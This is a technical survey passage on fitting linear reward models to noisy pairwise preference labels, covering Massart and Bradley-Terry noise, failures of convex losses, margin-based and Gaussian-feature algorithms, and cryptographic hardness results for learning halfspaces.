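Under random classification noise, the labels follow a linear reward, except that each is flipped at random with the same probability. Blum, Frieze, Kannan and Vempala found the first polynomial-time algorithm for this problem in 1996 (recounted in Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019, *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*). It works for any distribution of difference vectors, and its error gets arbitrarily close to OPT. Cohen soon found a polynomial-time algorithm that outputs a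 halfspace, which for preference data means a linear reward.

Uniform noise is easy to correct because its effect on averages is predictable. With 20% of labels flipped at random, the average of y times any feature shrinks to 60% of its clean value, and dividing by 0.6 restores it. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* notes that one can make any statistical query algorithm tolerate random classification noise, but that the conversion fails under Massart noise. With Massart noise, the shrinkage differs from pair to pair by unknown amounts.

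### When some pairs are harder to judge

An annotator who gets tired can still have the same error rate on every kind of pair. If the annotator labels half the pairs in the morning with no mistakes and half in the evening with 20% wrong, and pairs arrive in random order, every kind of pair has the same 10% chance of a wrong label. Mistakes are harder to correct when they depend on content, as when a tired annotator skims only the long answers.

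Bradley-Terry noise also depends on the content of the responses being compared. If their reward gap is s, the label contradicts the true ordering with probability 1/(1 + e^s), as the table shows.

| Size of score gap | Wrong labels, Bradley-Terry alone | Wrong labels, with 10% uniform flips added |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 48.0% |
| ln 3 ≈ 1.1 | 25.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 10.5% |

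A Massart bound of η = 0.25 requires every gap to be at least ln 3. If the gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, about 42% of the pairs violate this condition. The logistic loss still handles near-ties because the gap determines the flip probability under Bradley-Terry.

It can fail badly when the flip probability follows some other pattern. Suppose responses have two features, accuracy and politeness, and annotators like both. The data contain three kinds of pairs.

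| Share of pairs | Difference vector (accuracy, politeness) | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | (1, 0) | None |
| 25% | (1, 1) | 25% |
| 50% | (0, 0.05) | None |

The reward weights (1, 1) order every pair correctly and disagree with 6.25% of the labels. Logistic fitting, even with unlimited data, gives weights of about (2.9, −1.5). A large weight on accuracy best fits the perfect labels on the first kind of pair, but the noisy labels on the second kind are best fit by weights that sum to only about 1.1. The fit compromises by making the weight on politeness negative. Pairs of the third kind differ too little to prevent this, so the fitted reward gets all of them wrong, even though their labels are all correct. It disagrees with 56% of the labels overall, which is worse than guessing.

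If all three kinds of pairs had 25% of their labels flipped, the same method would give politeness a positive weight and order everything correctly. It fails because some of the labels are cleaner than that. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe this as a general feature of Massart noise. Compared with uniform noise at rate η, Massart noise only lowers flip probabilities, which gives the learner more information, yet algorithms that rely on the uniform rate fail under it.

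Replacing the logistic loss with another convex loss does not solve the problem in general. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2019) prove that for every decreasing convex loss there is a dataset with two features on which the minimiser misorders a share of the pairs equal to the smaller of η/(8γ) and one half. Here γ is the margin, the smallest distance of any difference vector from the true separating plane. When η = 0.25 and the margin is 1/16, the share is one half, so the fitted reward orders pairs no better than guessing.

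### An algorithm that works in rounds

The same paper gives the first efficient algorithm for Massart noise, with an error of at most η + ε for any ε > 0. The algorithm still minimises a convex loss, but it keeps the result for only some of the pairs and repeats the process on the rest.

If w orders a pair as the label does, the pair earns a credit of λ|w·z|. If not, it costs (1 − λ)|w·z|. The leakage parameter λ is set just above the noise bound, at η + ε. When e is the chance that w contradicts a pair's recorded label, the pair's average loss is

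(e − λ)|w·z|.

The true reward contradicts each label with probability at most η, so its loss is negative on every pair. Since the loss is convex, stochastic gradient descent, which takes small downhill steps on random samples, can find a w of length 1 with a negative average loss. For vectors of length at most 1 with margin γ, each round of the algorithm has four steps.

1. Run stochastic gradient descent on the pairs that remain, to get a w whose average loss is negative.
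2. Consider thresholds T that keep at least a share γε of these pairs, counting only pairs with |w·z| ≥ T, and pick the one with the lowest disagreement rate.
3. From now on, predict every pair above this threshold by the sign of w·z, and set those pairs aside.
4. Stop if less than a share ε of all pairs is left, and otherwise begin another round.

The vector w can have a negative average loss and still be inaccurate overall. Suppose λ is 0.3, and w gives 30% of the pairs a gap of 0.5 and contradicts 10% of their labels. It gives the other 70% a gap of 0.05 and contradicts 45% of their labels. The average loss is about −0.025, but the overall disagreement rate is 34.5%. Keeping only the pairs with a gap of at least 0.5 isolates the first group, where the rate is 10%. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that such a threshold always exists when the average loss is negative, because the loss could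 not be negative if the disagreement rate were above λ beyond every threshold.

The algorithm finishes after about 1/(γε) rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. When there is no margin, it first discards outliers and rescales the remaining vectors so that, whichever direction the plane faces, more than a tiny fraction of them lie far enough from it. The running time then stays polynomial in the number of features, 1/ε and the number of bits per feature.

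The output is a decision list of the form "use the first w if its gap is large enough, otherwise try the second". It predicts which of two responses an annotator will choose but does not score either one, so a developer cannot use it directly as a reward model.

A predictor with an error of η against recorded labels can also be wrong about many of the annotators' real preferences. With η = 0.25, the predictor disagrees with the recorded label at least 75% of the time on each pair it misorders, so it could misorder up to a third of all pairs and still have an overall error of 25%.

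### Why η is hard to beat

Suppose that annotators get a quarter of the labels wrong on a difficult topic that makes up 4% of the pairs, and label every other pair correctly. Then η is 0.25 and OPT is 0.01, but the algorithm above guarantees only that the error is at most a little over 25%.

In a 2022 paper on cryptographic hardness, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that if Learning With Errors takes nearly exponential time to solve, no polynomial-time learner of any kind can guarantee an error below order η, even when OPT is almost zero. In their theorem, OPT can shrink almost as fast as one over a power of the number of features. "Order η" here means cη for some constant c > 0 that the theorem does not specify. In the example, the limit would be 12.5% if c were 1/2, but only 0.5% if c were 1/50. A limit of 0.5% is below OPT, so the theorem would rule out nothing new.

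The theorem also applies only when η is a small constant, and 0.25 may be too large. The statistical query bound in *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness* covers every η below one half. It too has an unspecified constant, but the lower bound approaches η as η approaches one half. Diakonikolas and colleagues report that Nasser and Tiegel's later work removes the constant for statistical query algorithms. In the example, 25% is then essentially the best guarantee that any such algorithm, including the 2019 one, can achieve.

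In the statistical query proof, the labels' pattern lies along one hidden, random direction. Along that direction, points labeled +1 and −1 have different distributions, but both distributions have nearly the same low-order moments as a Gaussian. A learner that always predicts the more common label is wrong only as often as the rarer label occurs, and the proof shows that no efficient statistical query algorithm does noticeably better. A polynomial along the hidden direction separates most of the points by label, and it becomes a halfspace in the same way as Tiegel's polynomial.

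The cryptographic proof builds similar data from Learning With Errors samples. The noise in these samples blurs the boundaries between the two labels, which creates small regions where both labels are equally likely. Massart noise does not allow such regions, so Diakonikolas and colleagues remove them by cutting pieces out of the distribution of the points labelled −1.

### Faster fitting when there is a margin

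These lower bounds do not rule out reaching η + ε with fewer labels, or returning a usable reward. Diakonikolas and Zarifis (2025), in *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues independently achieved both for data with a margin. Each group's algorithm is simple and outputs a single weight vector. The table compares the number of labels needed for a margin of 0.1 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

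| Method | Output | Labels needed | At γ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 algorithm | Decision list | 1/(γ³ε⁵) | 3.2 billion |
| 2020 improvement | Linear reward | 1/(γ⁴ε³) | 80 million |
| Both 2025 algorithms | Linear reward | 1/(γ²ε²) | 40,000 |
| Slow search, with error OPT + ε | Linear reward | 1/(γ²ε) | 2,000 |

Both 2025 algorithms start from the loss (e − λ)|w·z|. Dividing it by the gap |w·z| would leave the disagreement rate minus a constant, which the learner wants to minimise but which is not convex. The algorithms therefore divide by the gap under the current weights and hold this divisor fixed while they take a step. The loss for that step is then convex and closely tracks the disagreement rate near the current w. A tiny gap would make the step very large, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues add γ to the divisor, while Diakonikolas and Zarifis never let it fall below γ/2.

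In the first version, called the Perspectron, each labelled pair moves the weights by a multiple of

(y − (1 − 2η)·sign(w·z)) · z/(|w·z| + γ).

With η = 0.25, the bracket has size 1.5 if w contradicts the label and 0.5 if w agrees with it. For the same gap, a disagreement therefore moves the weights three times as far as an agreement.

Fast algorithms may be unable to close the remaining gap between 40,000 and 2,000 labels. Diakonikolas and Zarifis cite evidence that every efficient statistical query algorithm needs a number of labels that grows as 1/ε², even under random classification noise. For slow methods, the number grows only as 1/ε.

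### Annotators who are better than Bradley-Terry predicts

A single bound η is loose for most pairs when a few near-ties have flip probabilities close to one half and the rest have much lower ones. Chandrasekaran and colleagues replace it with a bound that depends on the score gap. In their generalised linear model, a known function of the gap gives the maximum flip probability for each pair, and the true probability can be anything from zero up to that maximum. With the Bradley-Terry function, this describes annotators who are at least as reliable on every pair as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. If they are more reliable on some pairs, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model is misspecified and logistic fitting loses its guarantee.

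Their algorithm's error is at most ε above the average permitted flip probability. If half the pairs have a gap of 1 and half a gap of 3, the permitted probabilities are 26.9% and 4.7%. The guarantee is then about 16%, compared with 27% for an algorithm given only the largest probability. If annotators flip labels less often than permitted, OPT is lower, but the statistical query bounds again suggest that no fast algorithm can always reach it.

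The algorithm needs about 1/(γ²ε⁴) labels, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues leave open whether 1/ε² would be enough. It must also be given how flip probabilities depend on score gaps, including the scale of the scores. It still requires a margin, but the margin can be small enough to allow flip probabilities very close to one half, so near-ties no longer make the guarantee useless.

### When the "mistakes" are differences in taste

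Some labels contradict the common reward because people have different tastes. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues model this with a correlated probit, in which the responses' scores vary across people according to a joint Gaussian distribution. The learner has to find the average scores and the covariances between scores, which describe how tastes for different responses vary together. Pairwise comparisons cannot identify these covariances, even when some responses are more popular than others, so the method relies on people choosing the best of three responses.

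For three responses, the method first uses the pairwise win rates to find the average difference in score between each pair, relative to the spread of that difference. It then uses the frequency of each ranking of all three to find how the differences are correlated. To handle n responses, the method combines the results for many triples. If two triples share a pair, the spread of that pair's difference must be the same in both, which puts their estimates on the same scale.

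This takes polynomial time and a number of rankings that grows roughly as n²/ε² for accuracy ε. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that this growth is nearly optimal. But their bound also contains a factor of 1/p²⁴, where p is a lower bound on the probability of every ranking of any three responses. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, so p is at most 1/6 and the factor is at least 4.7 × 10^18. The theorem shows that the problem is tractable in principle, but it does not give a realistic number of labels.

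Cherapanamjeri and colleagues fit the models by maximum likelihood and used them to predict a person's choice between two items from that person's ranking of four others. On synthetic data with strong correlations and no average preferences, the correlated model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for the logit model, which reduces to Bradley-Terry for pairs. On real data the gain was small. Accuracy rose from 66% to 68% for one set of sushi rankings and stayed at 61% for jokes. When they trained the correlated model on pairwise comparisons instead, it did slightly worse than the logit model on all their real datasets.

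## What logistic fitting computes when labels are corrupted

Developers routinely fit reward models to labels that contain errors, and the fitting finishes in reasonable time. This is consistent with the hardness theorems, which concern the disagreement rate, because developers minimise the logistic loss instead.

### The loss stays convex whatever the labels

Write g = w·z for a pair's score gap. The logistic loss of the pair splits into two parts:

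log(1 + e^(−yg)) = log(e^(g/2) + e^(−g/2)) − yg/2.

The first part is convex in w and does not contain the label, and the second is linear in w. The average loss over a dataset is therefore a fixed convex function minus w·m/2, where m is the average of yz over all pairs. The labels affect the loss only through m, so wrong labels can move the minimum but cannot create a local minimum that is not global.

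*Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces with Gradient Descent via Soft Margins* (Frei, Cao and Gu, 2020) gives a bound on the number of gradient steps that holds for any labels and any number of features. If no difference vector is longer than 1, about 8,300 passes through the data bring the average loss within 0.01 of the lowest value that weights of length up to 10 can reach.

The hardness theorems therefore limit how well a linear reward fitted this way is guaranteed to agree with the labels, not how fast a computer can fit it. If Daniely's assumption holds, for instance, the logistic fit does barely better than guessing on some datasets where another linear reward gets nearly every label right.

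With neural reward models, fitting can also run normally and still give a bad result. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) used this loss to fit rewards to a simulated teacher's choices, and trained simulated robots on those rewards. When the teacher flipped 10% of its choices, the robots often performed poorly.

### Ninety-nine correct labels and one wrong one

Flipping the label of one pair among n changes m by 2z/n, so the resulting error in m is proportional to the length of the pair's difference vector z. In the simplest case, the only feature is the number of correct facts in a response, and the annotator prefers more facts. In 99 pairs, the first response has one more correct fact than the second, and the annotator labels them correctly. In the last pair, the first response is a long report with 1,000 more correct facts than the second, but the annotator selects the second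 by mistake.

Each pair contributes −yz·σ(−ywz) to the slope of the total loss. At w = 0 every σ is one half, so the 99 correctly labeled pairs contribute −49.5 and the mislabeled pair contributes +500, for a total slope of 450.5. Since this slope is positive and the loss is convex, the minimum is at a negative w. Setting the slope to zero gives w ≈ −0.003.

| Weight w | Total logistic loss | Disagreement rate |
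|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,031 | 1% |
| 0.003 | 71.5 | 1% |
| −0.003 (the minimum) | 68.8 | 99% |

With 1% of the labels wrong, the fitted reward puts every pair in the wrong order, so it matches only the one incorrect label. The score gaps on the correctly labeled pairs are tiny, but a developer who used this reward to choose the best of several answers would still get the one with the fewest facts.

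Other convex losses fail here too. At w = 0, the slope of any smooth loss that penalises wrong orderings is a negative multiple of m, and m is negative in this example. Correcting the loss for random flips multiplies m by 1/(1 − 2ρ), which does not change its sign. The fitted weight is negative when the wrong pair's difference is more than 99 times as large as the others.

Dividing the feature by 1,000 and multiplying w by 1,000 changes no score. The 99 correct pairs now have a feature difference of 0.001 and the wrong pair has a difference of 1, so the margin is 0.001, which is small enough to cause the failure.

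Scaling each difference vector to length 1 would fix this example by making all the differences equal, but it may not help when there are two features. Suppose the correct pairs have differences of about (0.001, 1) and (0.001, −1) in equal numbers, and the wrong pairs, which make up 1% of the data, have (1, 0). These vectors already have length 1, so scaling doesn't change them. By symmetry, the fitted weight on the second feature is zero, leaving the same problem as before in the first feature.

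The one-feature example is trivial to solve by choosing whichever of w and −w has the lower disagreement rate, which is 1%. It therefore shows a weakness of the logistic loss but does not show that the problem is computationally hard.

### What a margin guarantees

If we swap the two responses in half of the pairs, we get an example used in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012). The paper proves that, for any convex loss and any positive share of wrong labels, the minimiser's error can be arbitrarily close to 100%.

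A margin makes it possible to bound the disagreement rate. Suppose all difference vectors have length at most 1, and some reward orders all but a fraction ν of the pairs correctly, with each of those pairs at least γ from the separating plane. The fraction ν includes near-ties as well as wrong labels. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − t), where t = y(w·z). If w is that reward's weight vector, scaled to length 1/γ, the loss is zero on the well-separated pairs and at most 1 + 1/γ on the rest, so its average is at most ν(1 + 1/γ). The minimiser's average loss can't be higher, and every pair it misorders has a loss of at least 1, so its disagreement rate is also at most ν(1 + 1/γ).

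Ben-David and colleagues prove that no convex loss can improve this guarantee by more than a factor of 2 when the guaranteed error is below 100%. With a margin of 0.1 and ν = 1%, the hinge loss guarantees an error of at most 11%, while every convex loss can have an error of 5.5% on some dataset. At a margin of 1/99, the hinge guarantee reaches 100%, which matches the ratio of 99 at which the one-feature example fails.

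The lower bound uses halfspaces with a threshold, so it applies to comparisons with a baseline. For rewards without a threshold, the 2019 result on Massart noise gives a similar limit, of order η/γ.

Some convex losses are much worse than the hinge loss. If a reward misorders a pair by a gap of 100, the hinge loss is 101, the squared hinge loss is 10,201 and the exponential loss is e^100, or about 10^43. The worst-case error grows in proportion to 1/γ for the hinge and logistic losses, at least as fast as 1/γ² for the squared hinge loss, and exponentially in 1/γ for the exponential loss, until it reaches a constant.

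The logistic loss is classification-calibrated, which means that minimising it over all possible predictors also minimises the disagreement rate. This well-known result applies to a restricted class of predictors only if the class contains the best predictor of any kind. Linear rewards meet this condition if the labels follow Bradley-Terry with a linear reward. They don't meet it in the one-feature example, because the best predictor of the recorded labels picks the response with more facts when the difference is 1 and the one with fewer when it is 1,000. A preference classifier flexible enough to do this would match all the recorded labels, including the wrong one.

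### When the features are evenly spread

In the bad examples, many pairs lie very close to the separating plane and a few mislabeled ones lie far away. Frei and colleagues rule out the clustering near the plane by assuming that at most a share proportional to γ of the difference vectors lies within a distance γ of any plane. They also assume that either the vectors are bounded or very long ones are exponentially rare. Gaussian features meet both conditions.

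Under these conditions, gradient descent on the logistic loss reaches an error of order √OPT, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof scales the best weights to length V and bounds their loss on three groups of pairs.

- The pairs whose labels these weights contradict make up a share OPT, and each costs at most about V.
- The correctly ordered pairs within γ of the plane make up a share of order γ, and each costs less than 1.
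- The remaining pairs each cost at most about e^(−Vγ), which is negligible if V is a little larger than 1/γ.

The total loss is about OPT/γ + γ, which is smallest when γ = √OPT. The fitted reward's loss is no higher, and each pair it misorders has a loss of at least log 2, so the same bound limits its disagreement rate. If every pair is at least γ from the plane, the γ term disappears and the error is of order OPT/γ.

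The constants matter in practice. For two features spread evenly over a disc of radius 1, this argument bounds the error at about 8% when 0.01% of the labels are wrong, but at about 64% when 1% are wrong, a bound too weak to be useful.

Logistic fitting can produce an error that scales with the square root of OPT. *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss* (Ji, Ahn and colleagues, 2022) constructs a distribution with two bounded features on which the logistic minimiser's error is at least √OPT/(60π). This lower bound exceeds OPT only when OPT is below about 0.003%. For example, when one label in 100 million is wrong, the fitted reward's error is at least 53 times OPT.

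In Ji and colleagues' construction, the true weights point along the first feature. The wrong labels are on pairs far from the plane, and they limit the fitted weights to a length of about 1/√OPT. At that length, correctly labelled pairs within about √OPT of the plane still have small score gaps, so they still affect the fit. The construction includes a strip of these correctly labelled pairs where the second feature has the same sign as the first, and they cause most of the weights' tilt towards the second feature. The tilt angle and the share of pairs that the tilted weights misorder are both of order √OPT.

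The strip has sharp edges. If the density of difference vectors changes gradually with direction instead, the pulls from the two sides nearly cancel. Ji and colleagues prove that the error is then of order OPT for bounded features and OPT·log(1/OPT) for Gaussian features.

When the density has sharp edges, a second convex step reduces the error to the same order. This step uses the loss max(0, −t), which is zero on every correctly ordered pair, so correct labels near the plane no longer affect the weights. This loss alone has a trivial minimum at w = 0, so Ji and colleagues require w·v ≥ 1, where v is the direction found by logistic fitting.

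Even with Gaussian features, no single convex loss reaches an error of order OPT. Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020) show this in *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* by flipping the labels of most pairs whose difference vectors are unusually long. The same flips work against every convex loss that penalises wrong orderings, so an adversary doesn't need to know which loss the developer uses. The table compares the rates with all constants set to 1.

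| Difference vectors | Result | Rate | OPT = 1% | OPT = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not clustered near any plane, few very long | Logistic fitting achieves this | √OPT | 10% | 1% |
| Gaussian | Logistic fitting achieves this | OPT·log(1/OPT) | 4.6% | 0.09% |
| Gaussian | No convex loss guarantees less | OPT·√log(1/OPT) | 2.1% | 0.03% |
| Heavy tails, with the chance of a length above t falling as 1/t³ | No convex loss guarantees less | OPT^(2/3) | 4.6% | 0.2% |

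For Gaussian features, minimizing the convex logistic loss can increase the error above OPT by a factor that grows very slowly as OPT shrinks. This factor is much larger if the data contain many long difference vectors.

### Limiting what one pair can cost

A bounded loss stops a single pair from outweighing all the others. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^t), for example, is close to 0 when the reward orders a pair correctly by a wide gap and never exceeds 1 when the order is wrong. As Frei and colleagues note, the only convex functions that are bounded everywhere are constants. A convex curve lies on or above each of its tangents, so if it slopes anywhere, it rises without limit in one direction.

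In the one-feature example, the total sigmoid loss approaches 1 as w grows and is above 49 for every negative w, so the rewards with the lowest loss order the 99 correct pairs properly. But gradient descent that starts at w = 0 with small steps doesn't reach them, because the slope at w = 0 is (1,000 − 99)/4, or about 225, which makes w negative. The descent stops at a local minimum near w = −0.004, where the total loss is 49.6 and the reward again puts every pair in the wrong order.

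No polynomial-time method can minimize this loss on every dataset unless P = NP. Scaling up the weights that violate the fewest labels brings the total loss down to at most the number of labels they violate. Every violated label adds at least one half to the loss, so weights that minimize the loss violate at most about twice the minimum number of labels. Finding such weights for every dataset is NP-hard, by the earlier theorem on approximating the number of violations.

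Another way to limit the damage is to use a trimmed loss, which leaves out the k pairs with the highest loss and averages the rest. With k = 1, a large positive w brings the trimmed loss in the example close to zero, because the wrongly labelled pair is the one left out. A natural way to minimise the trimmed loss is to fit all the pairs, discard the one with the highest loss, and fit again. In the example, this discards a correctly labelled pair, because the first fit gives w ≈ −0.003, at which each correct pair has a loss of about 0.69 and the wrong pair has a loss of 0.05.

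The trimmed logistic loss can get arbitrarily close to zero exactly when dropping some k labels makes the others consistent. A fast method that always found the lowest value of this loss would therefore solve the maximum feasible subsystem problem.

Guarantees for non-convex losses thus need assumptions about the features. Diakonikolas and colleagues fix the length of w at 1 and divide the score gap in the sigmoid loss by a scale s. They assume that the density of the difference vectors, projected onto any two dimensions, is bounded and does not vanish near the origin. They prove that, for a suitable s, the loss is nearly flat only where w points close to the best direction or its opposite. Gradient descent can find a nearly flat point without finding the global minimum, and testing the points it visited on fresh labels identifies the best one. The error is of order OPT plus ε, even for the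 heavy-tailed features in the table.

The scale s has to suit the amount of noise. If s is too small, the loss depends mainly on pairs near the current plane, whose labels may all be wrong. If s is too large, long difference vectors dominate again. Since OPT is unknown, the method tries several values of s. The method needs on the order of d/ε⁴ labels, or about 120 million for 768 features and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The constants in the proof are also very loose. For Gaussian features, the proof's main step requires fewer than about one wrong label in 200 million.

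## When the features are well behaved: Gaussian data and margins

The hardness proofs so far use features and labels that are both chosen to make fitting hard. Real features come from a language model that nobody designed to hide a direction from the learner. Theorists therefore also study data whose features follow a simple distribution but whose labels can still be wrong in any pattern.

### Gaussian features

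If the features of a model's responses follow a single Gaussian distribution, with any mean and any correlations, then the differences between independent responses are Gaussian with mean zero. Rotating and stretching the features makes these differences standard Gaussian, so their coordinates are independent and have variance 1. This changes the weights of a linear reward but not which response it scores higher. Fitting a linear reward to such pairs therefore means learning a homogeneous halfspace under the standard Gaussian.

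In this setting, two rewards whose weight vectors are θ degrees apart disagree on θ/180 of the pairs, so at 9° they order 5% of the pairs differently. An adversary who controls the labels can't concentrate pairs near the true plane or create very long difference vectors.

Algorithms for this problem aim for an error of either C·OPT + ε, where C is a constant such as 3 or 10, or OPT + ε, which agnostic learning requires. Achieving the first takes time polynomial in the number of features and 1/ε, while the time for the second grows extremely fast as ε shrinks.

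### Getting within a constant factor of OPT

*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren, 2023) credits several earlier papers, including one by Awasthi, Balcan and Long, with polynomial-time algorithms for the first target. Awasthi, Balcan and Long use localisation, which repeatedly fits a convex loss to the pairs whose two responses get the closest scores under the current reward.

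If OPT is small, the average of yz over all pairs gives a rough first guess at the best direction w\*. Suppose the current weights w have length 1 and are within θ radians of w\*. Each round then has four steps.

1. Keep only the pairs in a band around the current plane, those with |w·z| ≤ b, where b is a constant multiple of θ.
2. On these pairs, minimise the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y(v·z)/τ) over weight vectors v close to w. The scale τ is a small fraction of θ.
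3. Scale the result to length 1 and use it as the new w. Its angle to w\* is at most θ/2.
4. Halve θ, b and τ, and begin another round, unless b has fallen to a constant multiple of OPT.

The band contains most of the pairs on which w and w\* disagree, so ignoring the others loses little information. Using only the band also limits the damage from wrong labels. Every v that the algorithm considers is close to w, so even a long difference vector in the band usually has a score gap of order θ. A wrong label then adds about θ/τ to the loss, which is a constant, rather than an amount that grows with the vector's length. The loss of w\* on the band is therefore small as long as few labels there are wrong. The minimiser's loss can't be higher, so the minimiser misorders few pairs in the band, and its angle to w\* must be small.

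An adversary can put all the wrong labels inside the band. Suppose OPT is 0.1%. With b = 0.5, the band contains 38% of the pairs, so at most 0.26% of its labels are wrong. With b = 0.02 that share can reach 6%, and with b = 0.004 it can reach 31%. The algorithm has to stop before wrong labels make up too large a share of the band. This happens at an angle of order OPT, so the final error is a multiple of OPT.

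Each round minimises a different convex loss on different pairs, so the limits on any single convex loss do not apply to the method. Huang and Juba report that error of order OPT is also possible in polynomial time when the features have a log-concave distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the density is concave. Gaussian and Laplace distributions are both log-concave.

### Getting within ε of OPT

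The main method for the second target is polynomial regression, which Kalai and colleagues introduced in the agnostic learning paper mentioned earlier. Bun and Steinke (2014), in *Weighted Polynomial Approximations*, call it essentially the only known technique for agnostically learning halfspaces with many features. The learner finds the polynomial p of a given degree that minimises the average of |p(z) − y|, which it can do with a linear program. It then picks a cutoff t and predicts +1 when p(z) is above t.

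To prove this, let f be the best halfspace, with values +1 and −1, and suppose some polynomial of the given degree differs from f by at most ε on average. Since |f(z) − y| is 2 on each mistake and 0 elsewhere, its average is 2·OPT. That polynomial's average loss is at most 2·OPT + ε, and the fitted polynomial p does at least as well. If the cutoff t is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the chance of a mistake on a pair is at most |p(z) − y|/2. The average error over all cutoffs is at most OPT + ε/2, so some cutoff does at least this well, and the learner can find a good one by testing cutoffs on fresh labels.

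The running time depends on the degree of the polynomial used to approximate the halfspace. The halfspace jumps from −1 to +1 at the plane, but a polynomial has to rise gradually. By Bernstein's inequality, a degree-k polynomial that stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from −L to L has a slope of at most k/L at the centre. Under a Gaussian, the polynomial needs to stay bounded out to roughly √k standard deviations, which limits its slope to about √k. To rise within a distance of order ε, it needs a slope of order 1/ε, so k must be about 1/ε² and the running time is d^O(1/ε²).

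For any fixed ε this is polynomial in d, but at ε = 0.1, with the unspecified constant set to 1, the degree is 100. A polynomial of degree 100 in the 768 features of small GPT-2 has about 10^133 coefficients. The difficulty is computational, since about d/ε² labels, or 77,000, contain enough information to find a good halfspace.

The fitted polynomial also takes the difference vector as input, so it is a preference classifier rather than a reward model. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite a later algorithm that runs in time d^poly(1/ε) and returns a halfspace, which gives a usable reward.

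### Why the exponent can't shrink much

Until 2023, the only hardness result for general algorithms did not rule out a much faster method. Klivans and Kothari had shown that the running time must be at least d^Ω(log(1/ε)) if a problem about noisy parities is hard. At ε = 0.1, log(1/ε) is 2.3, while 1/ε² is 100. Their argument could not give a higher bound, because an algorithm exists that solves their hard datasets in about that time. For statistical query algorithms, which include polynomial regression, earlier work had proved a bound that matches 1/ε².

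Two independent papers then closed most of the gap for all algorithms. Both take a secret direction s, cut space into thin slices perpendicular to it, and label the Gaussian points +1 and −1 in alternate slices. As with the layers of points described earlier, telling these labels from coin flips would solve lattice problems or Learning With Errors.

A halfspace in the right direction still has a tiny advantage over guessing on the striped labels. If ε is smaller than this advantage, a learner that guarantees error at most OPT + ε must get more than 50% accuracy on these labels, which would reveal that there is a secret.

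Tiegel applies this to stripes whose width is proportional to 1/√d, which gives a halfspace an advantage of order 1/√d. Reaching OPT + ε for ε of this size takes time nearly exponential in d if the lattice assumption holds. Diakonikolas and colleagues also cover larger values of ε, because they start from a version of continuous LWE whose secret vector is shorter, which makes the stripes wider. If LWE takes nearly exponential time, then for ε at or below 1/log^(1/2+c) d, with any constant c > 0, the time is at least

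d^Ω((1/(ε√log d))^α)

for every constant α < 2, up to a cap just below the time that brute force takes. The exponent nearly matches the 1/ε² of polynomial regression, apart from the factor √log d.

### Removing the threshold

The lower bound of Diakonikolas and colleagues needs halfspaces with a threshold because its proof uses two parallel planes. Huang and Juba's proof needs only one plane, which passes through the origin.

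In the older proof, the two planes are the edges of a stripe of points labeled +1. One halfspace predicts +1 above the lower edge, and the other predicts +1 below the upper edge. Both are right inside the stripe, and exactly one is right outside it. Their accuracies therefore add up to 100% plus the share of points in the stripe, so at least one is above 50%, but the proof doesn't show which.

Huang and Juba instead calculate the accuracy of the homogeneous halfspace with weights s. The projection t = s·z has a standard Gaussian distribution. Apart from a little noise, the label is +1 when t is between 0 and T/2, −1 when t is between T/2 and T, and so on with period T. For positive t, the halfspace is right on the first, third and fifth stripes and wrong on those between them. The Gaussian density falls as t grows, so each correct stripe holds slightly more points than the incorrect one that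 follows it. By symmetry, the same is true for negative t.

With T = 0.1, the first stripe contains 1.994% of the points and the second 1.989%. Over all the stripes, these tiny differences add up to an advantage of about one percentage point, so the halfspace gets 51% of the labels right. In general, the advantage is about T/10.

The formal proof treats the labels as a square wave, a function that alternates between +1 and −1, and writes it as a sum of sine waves. The noise in the LWE samples dampens each sine wave, and the fast ones most. Every term contributes a positive amount to the advantage, and the first term alone gives a lower bound of

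(T/2π²)·exp(−2π²σ²/T²),

where σ is the size of the noise. Huang and Juba choose σ no larger than a constant multiple of T, so the advantage stays proportional to T.

They conclude that, if LWE takes nearly exponential time, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees an error of

OPT + 1/log^(1/2+c) d

for homogeneous halfspaces under Gaussian features, for any c > 0. They state this for learners that return a halfspace, but the argument covers other predictors too. It also implies the earlier result for halfspaces with a threshold. Allowing a threshold can only lower OPT, so a learner for that larger class would also detect the stripes.

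An earlier proof by Tiegel needed no threshold. It compared the learner with a homogeneous halfspace, but only for ε of order 1/√d. Tiegel suggests that a better reduction from LWE would probably extend the range of ε. Adding irrelevant features has a similar effect. If the stripes depend on only n = log^(1+2c) d of the d features, the advantage is of order 1/√n, which is 1/log^(1/2+c) d. A learner that runs in time polynomial in d is still fast enough, as a function of n, to break Tiegel's assumption. Huang and Juba's answer is therefore not very surprising, and their contribution is mainly a direct proof from LWE with explicit running times.

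The theorem also can't be strengthened much. Polynomial regression reaches OPT + ε in polynomial time for any fixed ε, so fitting can be hard only when ε shrinks as d grows. Huang and Juba note that an error of OPT + O(1/√log d) is possible in quasi-polynomial time. The theorem's ε shrinks very slowly. With c = 0.1 and all constants set to 1, it is 0.28 for 4,096 features and still 0.12 for 10^15 features. These values show how the formula behaves and don't predict where fitting becomes hard for a particular reward model.

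### Five per cent wrong labels

The table compares the two kinds of guarantee on two datasets, one where the best reward disagrees with 5% of the labels and one where it disagrees with 0.1%. The factors 3 and 10 are example values of C, which the theorems usually leave unspecified.

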